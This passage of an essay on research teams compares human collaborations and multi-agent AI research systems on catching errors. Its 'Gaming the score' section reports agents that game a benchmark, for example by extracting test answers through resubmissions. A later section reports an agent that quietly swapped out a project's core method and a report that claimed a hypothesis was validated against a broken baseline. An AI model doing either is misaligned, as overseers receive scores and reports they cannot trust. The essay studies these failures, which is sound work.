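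The size of the effect is hard to judge. In their *Supplementary Information for Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans report that including the L ratio increased the explained variance by 167% for the developmental score and 17% for novelty. These are relative increases. If the other variables explained 1% of the variance, a 167% increase would bring the total to less than 3%.

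Most papers don't state who did what, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict the L ratio for 16.4 million of them from information such as the authors' earlier publications. The predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported ratios, so they accounted for less than half of the variation. Xu and colleagues also say that the direction of cause is unclear. A group that plans routine work may choose a hierarchy because it suits that kind of work. Like team size, the L ratio has been compared with novelty and citations, which are poor guides to whether a conclusion is correct.

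### Tasks that only one person did

Retractions are more relevant to the question, because they usually mean that a paper contained a serious error or fraud. Walsh, Lee and Tang (2019), in *Pathogenic organization in science*, compared 195 retracted papers with 349 similar papers that journals had not retracted. After allowing for team size, they found that retraction was more likely when the team had divided its work more. Their earlier conference paper (2018) reported the same result from a larger sample of 262 retracted papers and 494 others. Having more authors does not in itself seem to make retraction more likely.

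In a blog post about the research, Lee and Walsh say they measured the share of tasks that exactly one team member had done. They suggest that when one person prepares samples, another runs the test and a third does the statistics, each may have a different idea of what the others need. Uncertainties also get dropped as results pass from one person to the next, so shaky results can look firm. And each person may assume that somebody else has done the checking, so all of these problems can arise without anyone being dishonest.

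One of their examples is an immunology paper by the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, Thereza Imanishi-Kari and others. Baltimore said he could not independently judge Imanishi-Kari's results because he lacked her expertise in serology. Investigators accused Imanishi-Kari of misconduct, but a federal appeals panel cleared her in 1996. The other example is the accounting professor James Hunton, whose university concluded that he had fabricated data. Hunton was the only source of the data and gave his co-authors summaries. He said confidentiality agreements prevented him from telling them which firms it came from. His co-authors were in the same position as an analysis agent that receives only a table of scores.

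The comparison has several weaknesses. Walsh and colleagues did not assign how teams divided their work, and they found that retractions were also associated with high-stakes incentives and institutional corruption. A laboratory under pressure may both divide its work more and make more mistakes. Most errors never lead to a retraction. Far fewer than 1% of papers are retracted, so even a large relative increase would affect few papers.

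A retraction also requires somebody to find the problem. If specialised teams make their mistakes easier to trace, for instance because only one person could have made them, they will have more retractions without having made more errors. Retractions are also corrections, although late ones. *Rethinking the Value of Author Contribution Statements* (Andersen and Wray, 2021) examined 35 years of retractions in *Science* and found that research teams tend to retract papers and take responsibility for them together. So a team can still withdraw a claim once it learns about the error, even if no single member owns that claim.

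Lee and Walsh recommend that teams check one another's work independently, rotate tasks, train members in one another's methods, and let neighbouring tasks overlap. They acknowledge that this would probably make teams less productive. In the data-ordering project, tasks would overlap if the analysis agent also opened the evaluation log, which would take a few seconds.

### Agreement among people who work together

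Replication tests more directly whether a claim is right. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, studied 51,292 published claims that a drug or other chemical increases or decreases the activity of a human gene. They compared these claims with a large set of robot-run experiments on many types of cell. A claim counted as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

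The published claims had a success rate of 55.6%, compared with about 50% for random matching. The rate was 60.4% among claims about effects that were consistent across the robots' experiments.

Danchev and colleagues then looked at who had written the papers behind 2,493 claims, each supported by several papers. Pairs of papers with an author in common disagreed about the direction of the effect 1.1% of the time, compared with 11.1% for pairs with no author in common. Claims were more likely to replicate when the supporting papers came from separate groups of people, and less likely when a few scientists had written many of them. The replications therefore suggest that papers with shared authors agree more often for some reason other than greater care and accuracy.

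The odds of a claim replicating were 0.36 times as high in the most centralised community in the data as in the least centralised (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). If a claim from the least centralised community had a 75% chance of replicating (odds of 3 to 1), the same claim from the most centralised one would have a 52% chance (odds of 1.08 to 1). A claim supported by many papers from the same small community was only about as likely to replicate as a claim supported by one paper.

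The data-ordering project shows how this can happen. Assume, as in the earlier calculation, that the hypothesis starts at 0.60 and that a script has a bug 20% of the time. Now suppose three teams test the hypothesis and all three tests fail. The teams may have shared one script or each written their own, with bugs that are unrelated:

| | One failed test | Three failures, shared script | Three failures, separate scripts |
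|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result if the hypothesis is true | 22% | 15% | 1% |
| Probability of the hypothesis afterwards | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

When the teams share a script, the second and third add almost no evidence. If they write separate scripts, a true hypothesis would almost certainly pass at least one test, and the teams would then have a disagreement to investigate. An outsider who sees three failures but doesn't know whether the teams shared a script can't tell whether the probability that the hypothesis is true is 0.23 (shared) or 0.02 (separate).

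Communities that share authors also tend to share methods and read the same earlier papers. When Danchev and colleagues put all these factors into one statistical model, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect of the others. So the study does not show whether the people or their methods matter more. Centralised communities may also work on effects that are harder to reproduce. A robot experiment on different cells can give a different result from a paper that was right about the cells its authors used.

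### From candidate genes to consortia

Genetics seems to contradict this, because the field became more reliable as it became more centralised. In the 1990s and 2000s, small groups of researchers typically chose a "candidate gene" that they thought might cause a disease and tested whether a variant of it was more common in patients. The groups worked independently, and each usually handled its own hypothesis from start to finish. In 2002 Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed 166 reported associations that researchers had studied at least three times, and found that only six had replicated consistently.

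Later researchers joined large consortia, pooled their data, and searched the whole genome without choosing a gene in advance. Because they test about a million variants, they normally accept an association only if its p-value is below 0.00000005, the usual threshold of 0.05 divided by a million.

A hypothetical example shows why this worked. Suppose that 1,000 of a million variants really affect a disease, and that researchers are no better than chance at guessing which. If small studies test every variant with the usual threshold of 0.05 and detect 20% of the real effects, they will report 200 true associations and 49,950 false ones. If a consortium uses the strict threshold and has enough data to detect half of the real effects, it will report 500 true associations and, on average, 0.05 false ones. A small study that used the strict threshold would detect almost nothing, so the consortium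 needs the larger dataset as well as the strict threshold.

In 2014 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium compared about 37,000 people with schizophrenia and 113,000 without it, and found 108 regions of the genome associated with the illness. A year earlier it had studied more than 9,000 people with depression and reported that no variant passed its threshold for statistical significance. The consortium accepted this disappointing result without lowering the threshold, and larger studies later found dozens of associations. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 well-known candidate genes for depression in samples of up to 443,000 people, and found that as a group these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

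Groups that use a consortium's data can still share an error. Several groups used data from a consortium that studied height to argue that natural selection had made northern Europeans taller. In 2019 two teams repeated the analysis with data from the UK Biobank, a separate health study, and most of the evidence disappeared. The consortium had not fully removed the effects of small ancestry differences between its samples, and the resulting biases added up when researchers combined thousands of genetic variants. The strict significance threshold did not prevent this because it protects only against chance, and this bias ran through all the data. Comparing the two datasets revealed the problem because the UK Biobank did not have the same bias.

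### A retracted paper about rigour

Psychologists have also tried to show that better procedures make findings more reliable. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which four laboratories tested 16 new findings and then repeated one another's experiments. The researchers used large samples, shared their methods, and said they had preregistered their work (recorded the hypotheses and analyses in advance). They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and credited these practices for the result.

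For comparison, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a 2026 study in *Nature*, attempted to replicate claims from 164 papers in 54 journals and succeeded with 49.3% of the papers. The gap is large, but the two groups of findings are very different. The four laboratories chose which effects to test after running pilot studies, and they had no comparison group of findings tested without the rigorous practices. As Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer argue in a critique that *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023) quotes, such a design cannot support the claim that the practices caused the high rate.

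*Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* also points out that the laboratories originally planned to test whether an effect gets smaller merely because scientists study it, an idea known as the decline effect. Their plans did not mention replicability as an outcome, although the project's paper stated that the researchers had preregistered their analyses. *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) describes a search of the project's files that turned up a 2018 analysis plan with "Decline Effect" in its title.

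*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. The reasons included misstated hypotheses, missing preregistration, and the choice of outcomes and analyses "with knowledge of the data". Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, adds in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* that it was inconsistent about which studies counted as the original discoveries. Two reviewers had complained before publication about missing details of the pilot studies, but the people who could have acted on the criticism published the paper anyway.

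Changing a hypothesis after seeing the data is a normal part of the revision loop. The researchers' mistake was presenting the new claim as one they had planned to test. The data that suggested a hypothesis cannot independently test it, and unless readers know when the hypothesis changed, they cannot tell that it still needs a new test. A team of AI agents could easily make the same mistake if the agent that writes the paper receives the final hypothesis without the earlier ones.

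The concerns in the retraction notice do not include invented data, so the 86% can still be read as a rough estimate of how often these particular effects replicated, on the researchers' own unusual definition of success. It is not evidence that preregistration or large samples produced that rate. The general argument for both practices doesn't depend on this paper, and there is much better evidence for it from genetics.

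### The loose cable at OPERA

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, a group of more than 150 physicists, announced that neutrinos appeared to have travelled faster than light. The neutrinos travelled about 730 kilometres from CERN to a detector under Gran Sasso in Italy, and seemed to arrive 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. The physicists had spent months looking for a mistake. Some members thought it was too early to publish and did not sign the paper. The others described the result as an anomaly, offered no theory to explain it, and asked outsiders to examine it.

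The measurement depended on many auxiliary assumptions. CERN had produced the neutrinos in pulses about 10,500 nanoseconds long, so the physicists didn't know when any particular neutrino had left CERN. They had inferred the early arrival statistically from thousands of neutrinos, and critics suspected an error in this step. CERN then sent pulses about 3 nanoseconds long. The 20 neutrinos that OPERA detected from these pulses also seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early.

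This second test ruled out one explanation and looked like a successful replication, but it used the same clock and cables as the first. Over the following months the physicists checked the timing equipment and found that an optical fibre carrying the GPS signal was not properly connected. The poor connection delayed the signal and made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 73 nanoseconds too early. A clock running at slightly the wrong speed had offset part of this error.

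They still needed to know whether the connection had been loose while they collected the data. Another detector in the same underground laboratory, called LVD, had recorded some of the same cosmic-ray particles as OPERA. The physicists compared the two sets of arrival times and found that OPERA's clock had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in 2008 and stayed that way until the end of 2011. In March 2012 physicists on another experiment, ICARUS, reported that neutrinos from the same beam travelled at a speed consistent with that of light. After the OPERA team corrected its original data, the early arrival shrank to 6.5 nanoseconds, which was within the margin of error.

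So OPERA, a large and highly specialised collaboration, traced its own error, as the climate scientists did with their model. No single physicist needed to understand everything, because the people who understood the timing equipment could reopen the result and the group could withdraw it. But the correction also led OPERA's spokesperson and physics coordinator to resign in March 2012, after a divided vote of confidence.

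The case is also unusually favourable because the result contradicted one of the best-supported theories in physics, so almost everyone expected to find a mistake and kept looking. If the same loose cable had made the neutrinos appear to travel at the expected speed, probably nobody would have checked it.

### Four causes that usually come together

Larger teams tend to be more specialised, their members are less independent of one another, and they rely more on agreed procedures. Nobody has properly separated the effects of these differences in real research. Cummings (2018), in *Science Policy Research Report*, reviewed the literature and found no published experiment that randomly varied the size of scientific teams. Most large studies also include only teams that published something, so they may miss a team that tested a hypothesis, found it false and rightly dropped it. The number of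 authors can also be a misleading measure of team size. Cummings gives the example of a paper with five authors from a project that had nine members, because people joined and left during the project.

Team size helped the genetics consortia mainly because more groups brought more patients. One analyst with the same data and threshold would have found the same associations. Adding AI agents is therefore unlikely to help if they all analyse the same small experiment.

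Specialisation seems most dangerous when nobody else can see the specialist's evidence. Both teams divided their work, but Hunton's co-authors had only his summaries, while OPERA's physicists could examine the cables and another detector's records. This would explain why specialisation is associated with retractions even though some very specialised collaborations correct themselves.

Independence matters most when the error is in something the researchers would otherwise share. The UK Biobank and the LVD detector were useful because their data did not come from the suspect source. Having independent groups run their own studies was not enough in candidate-gene research, because each group could repeat the same mistake of testing a weak guess on too few people.

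A procedure agreed in advance would have prevented much of that, because it stops researchers from lowering their standards or changing the question after they see the results. But it cannot reveal an assumption that nobody thought to question. OPERA's second run used a better procedure than the first but repeated the error, because both runs used the same faulty connection.

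## One agent against several on tasks with a score

Experiments with AI agents can separate differences that usually occur together in human teams, such as size and specialisation. A researcher can give one agent and a group of agents the same model, tools and task, and change only the division of labour. If the task has a score, the researcher can also see immediately which did better. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 come close to this design, but each leaves something uncontrolled. A score also measures the result, not the reasoning behind it.

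### Tasks that split well and tasks that do not

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks with five ways of organising the work. In the baseline, one agent did everything. Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, which is division by delegation, an orchestrator gave out subtasks and checked the replies. Decentralised agents debated until they agreed. The hybrid arrangement had an orchestrator but also let agents talk to each other directly in some cases. One model became unavailable partway through, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and organisation.

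Kim and colleagues kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same for single agents and groups. Without an equal budget, a group could do several times as much reasoning as a single agent and might win for that reason alone. With one, each member has less computing available for its own reasoning, and messages use up part of the budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while a centralised group took 27.7.

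The results varied widely. On financial analysis, a centralised group raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, independent agents lowered the average score from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%, and every other kind of group also did at least 39% worse than one agent. Averaged over all the benchmarks and kinds of group, the change was −0.3%.

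The agents' records suggest that the result depends on whether a task splits into independent parts. For a financial question, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news about regulators. In Minecraft, one agent can craft a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. The orchestrator gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third did anything necessary. In the data-ordering project, agents could test several orderings at the same time, but training a model, evaluating it and interpreting the result would not split this way because each step depends on the one before.

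Groups also tended to help less when a single agent already scored above about 45%. If this holds generally, groups will be worth their cost on fewer tasks as models improve. But the pattern rests on only six benchmarks, and it became statistically uncertain when Kim and colleagues accounted for that small number.

None of the six benchmarks requires an agent to decide what a surprising result means for an open question, as research does. Besides finance and Minecraft, they cover web searches, office tasks, software bugs and work at a computer's command line. Fixing bugs is the closest to research, since it requires finding out why something failed, and the groups did 2% to 15% worse at it than one agent.

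### What a seventeenfold amplification measures

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents, whose work nobody checked, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under an orchestrator. The 17.2 figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents failed 53.4% of the time and a group that failed every task would have failed less than twice as often.

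The figure is a "trace-level" measure. Kim and colleagues analysed the text that agents produced during each run and estimated how much extra work came from failures of coordination. A single agent has no one to coordinate with, so its value is 1. The comparison that most readers probably have in mind is the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which can be worked out from the average success rates:

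| Organisation | Average success | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised, with an orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents therefore failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and groups with an orchestrator failed about as often as a single agent. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, the trace-level figure did not significantly predict success on its own. It also cannot measure errors that pass down a chain of agents, as in the data-ordering project, because independent agents never receive one another's work.

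They also counted how often an agent overlooked needed information that had already come up in the task, a measure more relevant to lost clues. The baseline rate was between 15.8% and 25.2%. It fell to 8.3% with an orchestrator but stayed at 24.1% with independent agents. An orchestrator that combines several replies can therefore lose less information than an agent working alone, which counts against the simplest version of the argument that division breaks revision. But this measure covers facts that the agents had already established. If a subagent never mentions that two scores have identical digits, the count probably wouldn't include that omission.

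### Three ways to edit a training script

The next two experiments use a task closer to the data-ordering project. In Autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent edits the script that trains a small language model. The agent then trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the model predicts unseen text better than before. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would use to encode each byte of that text, so lower is better.

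*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for AI agents to improve a model's training script. In the first, a single agent made one proposal per round. In the subagent system, three workers each edited and tested their own copy of the script, and a coordinator tried to merge the edits if more than one helped. In the relay, specialists in architecture, training schedules and efficiency took turns editing a single copy. After six turns the system trained the model once, and an engineer agent attempted a repair if the script crashed. All three systems had the same starting script, data, graphics card, training time per proposal and shared file of past successes and failures.

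With five-minute training runs, the subagents made seven improvements in 50 rounds and the relay made three. The single agent improved the script early and then stalled. But the subagent setup's three workers could make 150 proposals in that time, while the relay could make only 50. The subagents therefore made 4.7 improvements per 100 possible proposals and the relay made 6, so the relay was no worse per attempt. The models also differed, since the coordinator and the engineer ran on GLM-4.7 while the single agent used only GLM-4.6V. With counts this small, chance could also explain much of the difference.

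The subagents kept returning to one setting, the ratio of the width of the model's feed-forward layers to that of the rest of the network. They reduced it from 4 to 0.75 over many rounds and mostly neglected other parts of the design. Working in separate contexts did not lead them to different ideas, perhaps because all three used the same model and read the same file of past results.

Each reduction that helped was evidence that narrower layers were better, but the subagents could keep narrowing them without knowing why. Narrower layers might help because they make each training step faster, so more steps fit in five minutes. An agent that proposed this explanation could have tested it by looking for other ways to save time, instead of only narrowing the layers further.

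The relay explored more widely. In one successful proposal, the specialists changed the model's attention pattern, its learning-rate schedule and the size of an embedding table at once. This let them find changes that only work together, but made the results hard to interpret. If such a bundle fails, you can't tell from the score which change was to blame, which is the Duhem problem again, and even if it succeeds, one of the changes may have done harm.

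Missing imports, logical errors and mismatched dimensions also accumulated as the script passed between specialists. Each specialist received the current code and a short summary of the earlier edits, and the code wasn't run until all six turns were over. This is good evidence that handoffs can introduce errors, but it doesn't show that a single agent attempting equally complicated edits would have made fewer. A quick test after each turn might also have prevented many of the errors.

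### Teams with a shared record

In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) gave the Autoresearch task to nine agents without an orchestrator. Three analysts proposed experiments and six experiment agents ran them. The agents sorted themselves into teams by research direction, such as the model's architecture or its training schedule. They shared a record containing the current best script, the result of every experiment, a forum for criticising proposals and a list of dead ends. If a team went about ten experiments without an improvement, the agents could reopen the discussion and form new teams.

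Gao and colleagues compared the group with Autoresearch's single agent. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, started from the same script and ran five-minute experiments on the same type of processor. The comparison matched the number of experiments but not the amount of reasoning, and the group used more tokens.

The original script scored 0.998. The group lowered this to about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. The group may find a good script sooner, but its lead in score was small. After 50 experiments, the group had reached 0.9777 and the single agent 0.9790. Much of that 0.0013 gap could be luck, since changing only the random seed typically moves a score by about 0.0007. Two further runs of the group ended at 0.9795 and 0.9780, both worse than its first. In a longer run, the single agent reached 0.9773 after 83 experiments, about level with the group's 0.9777 after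 71.

The second comparison favours the group more clearly. Gao and colleagues gave both systems the group's best script, which scored 0.9777, and the same list of dead ends. The group accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and lowered the score to 0.9730, while the single agent accepted none in 100. The gap in scores is nearly seven times the usual variation between seeds. One of the group's seven improvements was only a recalibration of the starting score, but the others came from several parts of the design. The first was a change to the order of operations in the model's attention mechanism. The single agent never proposed this change and kept adjusting settings that the group had already tuned.

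This is the best evidence in the four experiments that a group can keep finding alternatives after a single agent has run out. But it comes from one run of each system, and the single agent started from a script that the group had developed. The single agent might have found more to improve in a script it had developed itself.

### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Gao and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used the language-model task and three biomedical tasks: predicting whether a drug blocks a channel in the heart, how cells signal to one another, and how strongly a drug binds to proteins in blood plasma. Higher scores are better in every column except the first, where lower is better.

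| Version | Language model | Heart channel | Cell signalling | Plasma binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.9777 | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 |
| No analysts | 0.9817 | 0.738 | 0.858 | 0.813 |
| No comments between agents | 0.9814 | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 |
| Teams fixed in advance | 0.9833 | 0.807 | 0.628 | 0.811 |
| No comments and no shared record | 0.9833 | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 |

The full system scored highest on every task, but the removal that lowered the score most varied by task. Most of these scores come from single runs, and repeated runs can change the comparison. On the heart-channel task, the full system averaged 0.853 over three runs, the same score as the agents that shared nothing, so there is no sign that sharing helped on that task.

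On the language-model task, six agents worked without sharing anything, and five of them found the same first improvement, halving the amount of text processed before each update of the model. Gao and colleagues estimate that such duplicates used roughly a third of the budget. The agents later found different improvements, but no agent could combine them.

The run with fixed teams contains the clearest case of lost revision. Two analysts had set conditions that would falsify their team's hypothesis. Both conditions were met, but the rules did not allow the agents to reorganise, so the teams carried on. The run produced no improvement after its fifth, even when Gao and colleagues extended it from 47 experiments to 71. This fits the argument that division breaks revision, because the agents who could tell that a hypothesis had failed could not redirect the work.

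How much fixing the teams hurt the score is harder to establish, because Gao and colleagues also chose those teams in advance and may have chosen badly. When the agents formed their own teams and then had to keep them, they reached 0.9806. When they were given the exact teams from the successful run and had to keep those, they reached 0.9794. Better starting teams therefore recovered about 70% of the loss. The remaining gap of 0.0017 is about as large as the spread between the full system's own three runs, which ranged from 0.9777 to 0.9795. The freedom to reorganise may have helped, but this experiment cannot confirm it.

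The number of agents mattered little. Two agents, one analyst and one experiment agent, also reached 0.9777, and four reached 0.9778. Fourteen did worse, at 0.9821. On a protein task, where higher scores are better, two agents scored 0.874 and nine scored 0.670. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise found that adding copies of a model eventually lowered accuracy, though they used older models and question-answering tests. In the two-agent version, as with the Researcher and Coder in *TasteVal*, one agent chooses the experiments and another runs them. If this split is enough to match nine agents, the group's results probably owe more to the analyst and the written record than to the number of agents.

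### Nine agents on an alignment problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which each agent had more freedom. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. People may face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (trained model's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

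For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked in parallel and divided the research by hypothesis, with each taking its own ideas from proposal to result. They posted findings on a forum and shared their code. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23.

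This result is impressive, but it is little evidence about the effect of dividing the work. Nobody gave one agent working alone the same 800 hours, and the agents could invent new methods, whereas the two people tuned old ones. A more useful comparison is between two groups of nine agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. They gave each agent in one group a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, and assigned no directions to the other group.

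The group assigned varied directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. Wen and colleagues sorted every idea into one of eleven families and measured how evenly the agents were spread among them. Without assigned directions, the agents quickly crowded into a few families, such as training the strong model on its own predictions, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Kitcher's chemists crowd in a similar way, all choosing the method that looks best unless something draws a few of them away. The better results with assigned directions also support the suggestion that a designer can assign alternatives to AI agents. But the benefit came from varied hypotheses, and running nine agents did not produce that variety by itself.

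Wen and colleagues also tried a fixed workflow, in which the agents had to propose ideas, plan, write code, run a small test, train fully and analyse the results in that order. Agents without a set workflow did better. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, these agents would first check it with a small experiment, whereas agents following the workflow rushed into full training. These observations come from development runs, not a controlled test. They suggest that a rigid sequence of stages can hinder revision even when one agent performs every stage and no information is lost in a handoff.

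### Gaming the score

Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it without using the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best. Agents also extracted the answers to test questions by changing one prediction, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score rose.

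That last trick is competent hypothesis testing. The agent guesses an answer, predicts how the score will change if the guess is right, and revises the guess when the score falls. But it is learning about the test, not about how to supervise a stronger model. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, so they do not account for the 0.97. Still, none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the old ones.

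Testing the methods elsewhere gives a better idea of what the agents had learned. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it about doubled the human result. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The failure is not decisive, because they tried only one idea and suspect that they obtained the strong model's judgments too crudely. But it shows why a claim such as "this method improves supervision" needs a test outside the models and data that produced it.

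A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), made such tests a larger part of its design. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, one at a time, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks. They searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model less capable. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 used the same approach to train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored close to the released model on alignment.

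The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Each researcher submitted one idea, while the agents could keep testing and changing theirs, so the comparison partly measures the value of feedback. Chen and colleagues also found that starting the agents from the human ideas did not help. This is compatible with the earlier finding about starting directions, since ideas can be good without adding variety. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), has a bolder title than the paper, whose claim is limited to "well-characterized" failures. The study's main comparison is again between agents and people, so it doesn't show whether one agent would have done as well as several.

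### How much an accepted change proves

When one of these systems accepts a change, it in a sense revises a hypothesis about which script or method is best. The hypothesis may be very narrow, though, and the evidence for it may be weak. Gao and colleagues tested the evidence more carefully than most. Their system accepted a change immediately if it beat the current best score by more than twice the variation between seeds. If the gain was smaller, an agent repeated the run with a new seed, and the change had to beat the best score both times.

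To estimate how much protection this gives, suppose that the current best score is exact and that repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.0007. A change that does nothing then has about a 26% chance of acceptance, compared with 50% if a single win were enough. A change that lowers the score by 0.0005, about as much as several of the changes the group accepted, has about a 60% chance. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that such a change is real by only about 2.3 (0.60/0.26). The evidence for the larger improvements is much stronger.

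A search may find a large improvement without testing what caused it. In one of the group's runs, widening the model lowered the score by 0.0036. The change nearly doubled the number of parameters and also corrected a scaling factor in the learning rate. The analysts credited most of the gain to the correction. They may have been right, but the experiment made both changes at once, and the search could continue without testing them separately.

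The analysts did something closer to hypothesis revision. After a success, they had to say which property of the change had made it work and propose another change with the same property, so each explanation led to a prediction that could fail. The final report on the run also listed what would count against its general conclusions. One conclusion was that taking more steps matters more than processing more text when training time is limited. A benchmark where doubling the steps brought no gain would count against it. This is much more than a high score requires. In research that has no score, these explanations and lists would be the natural place to look for revision.

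The acceptance rule also requires a second run for a small apparent gain but not for an apparent failure. In the data-ordering project, the faulty script produces a tie, which the rule counts as no improvement. The system would therefore reject ordering after one test and could add it to the list of dead ends. The other agents would then avoid it unless they could say what they would do differently. The list helps agents avoid repeating real failures, but here it would make them less likely to discover that the test was wrong.

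The group's score could still keep rising. Its agents would find gains in the learning rate or the width of the layers, and a chart of their progress would look no different. To recover the hypothesis, one of them would have to read the log of a failed experiment and ask why it failed. Wen and colleagues say agents can do this. In their account, an automated search that scores ideas only by outcome might abandon a whole direction because of one unstable training run, while an agent could find the fault in the log, fix it and try again. None of the four experiments measured how often a single agent or a group does so.

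## Groups of agents on open-ended research questions

An open-ended research question has no score, so someone has to judge whether a failed experiment counts against the hypothesis or against the test. Groups of agents differ in who may make that judgment and change the hypothesis. In some pipelines, an agent that never ran the experiment decides, while in other groups each agent decides for its own hypothesis. When the work needs a laboratory, people have often made part of the decision.

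### Six agents, four ideas

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) divided research among agents by stage. Six agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, generated ideas, turned them into hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated the output, decided on revisions and outlined the paper. A coding agent, Claude Code, ran the experiments and drafted the text. When the evaluation agent reported a failure, a separate Revision Agent chose whether to change the idea, change the hypotheses or ask another model for advice.

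Three of the four projects failed. One of the failed projects concerned world models, networks that predict what will happen next in an environment. These models usually learn to reproduce every pixel of a scene. The idea agent proposed training them instead to reproduce the features that a vision-language model extracts from the scene.

The next two agents set up a comparison with Dreamer, an established world-model method, and planned to train on a fixed set of recorded frames. Dreamer has to gather new experience as it learns, so the planned comparison was unsound. Because the instructions also mentioned modern machine-learning practices, Claude Code rewrote Dreamer in a different programming framework. The rewritten version received dummy rewards of zero, so the part that learns from rewards learned nothing. Another coding error stopped the new training signal from reaching the part of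 the model it was supposed to train, so the experiment never tested the idea.

A report on the results still included the line "Hypothesis successfully validated!" because the new model matched the baseline. But the baseline had scored 95% below its published level, so both systems were broken. As in the data-ordering project, the tie was a sign of a problem with the test.

The evaluation agent eventually recognized that the broken set-up was to blame and called for a complete reimplementation before anyone tested the hypothesis again. That was the right response to this instance of the Duhem problem, but the agent had no authority to order a reimplementation, and the project ended after a single run. According to Trehan and Chopra, the Revision Agent seldom had anything to do because people stopped most failed experiments first, so the pipeline's failures are weak evidence about whether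 its agents could have revised their hypotheses.

Every agent could open every file in a shared folder, including the raw logs, but Trehan and Chopra traced over-optimistic evaluations to agents that relied on summary reports from the execution stage without examining those logs. An analysis agent can evidently miss a clue even when the handoff includes it.

Separate evaluation did catch one unannounced change. Another project was meant to combine a world model with a planning method called differentiable tree search. Training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced the tree search, the core of the idea, with a simpler method. The evaluation agent noticed that the project's name no longer described its algorithm.

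The successful project tried to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It sampled several answers to each prompt and measured how much their meanings varied, on the theory that a jailbreak would make the model inconsistent. The method detected jailbreaks poorly, and the Revision Agent then changed the question from whether it worked to why it failed. One of the new hypotheses was that well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words every time, so the detector measures little variation and classifies the prompt as safe. This pattern accounted for 73% to 97% of the jailbreaks the method missed. Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research with AI systems as first authors, accepted the resulting paper.

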